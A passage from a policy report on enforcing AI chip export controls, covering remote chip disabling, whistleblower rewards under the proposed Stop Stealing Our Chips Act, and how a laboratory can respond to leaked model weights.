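Blacklisting also makes it harder to get replacement parts, but the effect is slow. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year found at a US supercomputing centre, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would lose about 225 in five years. Refusing software updates would leave bugs and security flaws unfixed, but the chips could keep running.

A repair request may be more useful as evidence. If someone sends in a chip whose serial number is on a list of missing chips, the manufacturer can find out who has it. The manufacturer should record the number and tell BIS before refusing the repair. The sender might be an innocent second-hand buyer who could help investigators find the seller.

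A designer could go further and build chips that can be disabled remotely, either by sending a signed command or by withholding a signed renewal that the chip needs every few months. The command would never reach a chip on a closed network, but the chip would still stop working when its last renewal ran out.

The main argument for disabling a missing chip is that it reduces the gain from diversion instead of raising the penalty. A buyer in Shenzhen would pay much less for a chip that might stop working after six months, even if the seller were a shell company that no court could reach.

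However, there are strong arguments against disabling chips remotely. Anyone who stole the signing key could shut down honest customers' data centres, and foreign governments might fear that the US government would do the same in a trade dispute. If a system covering a million chips wrongly disabled one in 1,000, it would also stop 1,000 lawful chips. Remote disabling would do little about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install the necessary update.

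For now, when chips fail to report their location, holding the next delivery seems a better response, because suppliers can easily reverse it if the operator turns out to be honest.

### Rewards for informants

The parties to a diversion seldom have a reason to report it, but a warehouse worker or an accountant might do so for a reward, which the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer. A House committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own by unanimous consent on 20 May, but the Act had not become law by early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* names three chip bills that leaders have agreed to add to the final defence package, and this Act is not among them.

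Under the Senate text in the Congressional Record (2026), an informant could receive 10% to 30% of the fine BIS collects. A maximum fine on the $7.6 million order would bring the informant $1.5 million to $4.6 million. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to update the informant every 90 days. Informants could be foreigners and could report anonymously, though BIS might require a name before paying. An employer that dismissed an informant would owe double back pay.

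This approach is modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has paid informants more than $2.2 billion. Since that programme also pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, Grunewald infers that they helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion. He adds that there is too little research on how the programme affects lawbreaking, although existing studies suggest that it reduces fraud.

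Rewards could tempt employees to exaggerate, or to bypass their company's compliance staff. The Senate text requires informants to submit information under penalty of perjury and lets BIS bar people who repeatedly file reports that are not credible. It generally excludes compliance and audit staff from rewards, but they can qualify if they raised the problem internally at least 120 days earlier.

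A harder problem is that the reward is a share of the fine collected, so the informant gets nothing if the violator is a shell company in Malaysia that never pays. The House version is stricter in one respect, since Representative Kean's June 2026 amendment to add it to the defence bill would have limited awards to cases with fines above $1 million. Congress could avoid tying rewards to fines by paying a modest fixed amount for information that leads BIS to the chips themselves.

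BIS would also need enough staff to read the reports. The Senate text would eventually pay for the programme out of fines, but BIS would have to start it with money from its existing budget. Until the Act passes, informants can use reward programmes at the Justice Department and, for sanctions violations, the Treasury.

### When model weights have leaked

A laboratory should first find out whether the leaked file is readable. If it is encrypted and the key is safe, the laboratory can replace the key, delete the old one and send its partners newly encrypted copies. The stolen file is then useless unless someone breaks the encryption.

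If the leaked file is readable, the laboratory should save a copy and record where it appeared before asking anyone to remove it. Otherwise it may lose the evidence it needs to read the mark identifying the recipient. It should then stop releasing keys to the partner whose copy leaked, and hold back new versions until it knows how the leak happened. If an intruder took the file, rather than a dishonest employee, they may have taken other files too.

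Takedown notices can make a leaked model harder for casual users to find, but they did not stop LLaMA from spreading. They are most useful in the first hours and against companies that openly sell access to the model. The laboratory can also warn cloud providers, whose terms may let them close the accounts of customers who run it.

The laboratory also has to assume that somebody will remove the model's safeguards. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the laboratory can use its own copy to look for flaws in widely used programs and report them before attackers find them. It should tell the government which dangerous tasks the model can do, so that officials can warn the people most at risk.

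Punishing the source of a leak will usually depend on the contract, now that the export control written for weights is gone. The loss from a leak is difficult to prove, so the contract could set the damages in advance. They should be higher than for a diverted chip, since a partner that sold the weights may keep its gain even after the laboratory catches it. At a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed four times the gain for selling to lose money on average, compared with three times if the partner lost its gain when caught.

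The laboratory can also change how it delivers the next model. If a partner previously received readable weights, the laboratory could supply the new weights only inside confidential computing hardware, or keep them and let the partner use the model over the internet.
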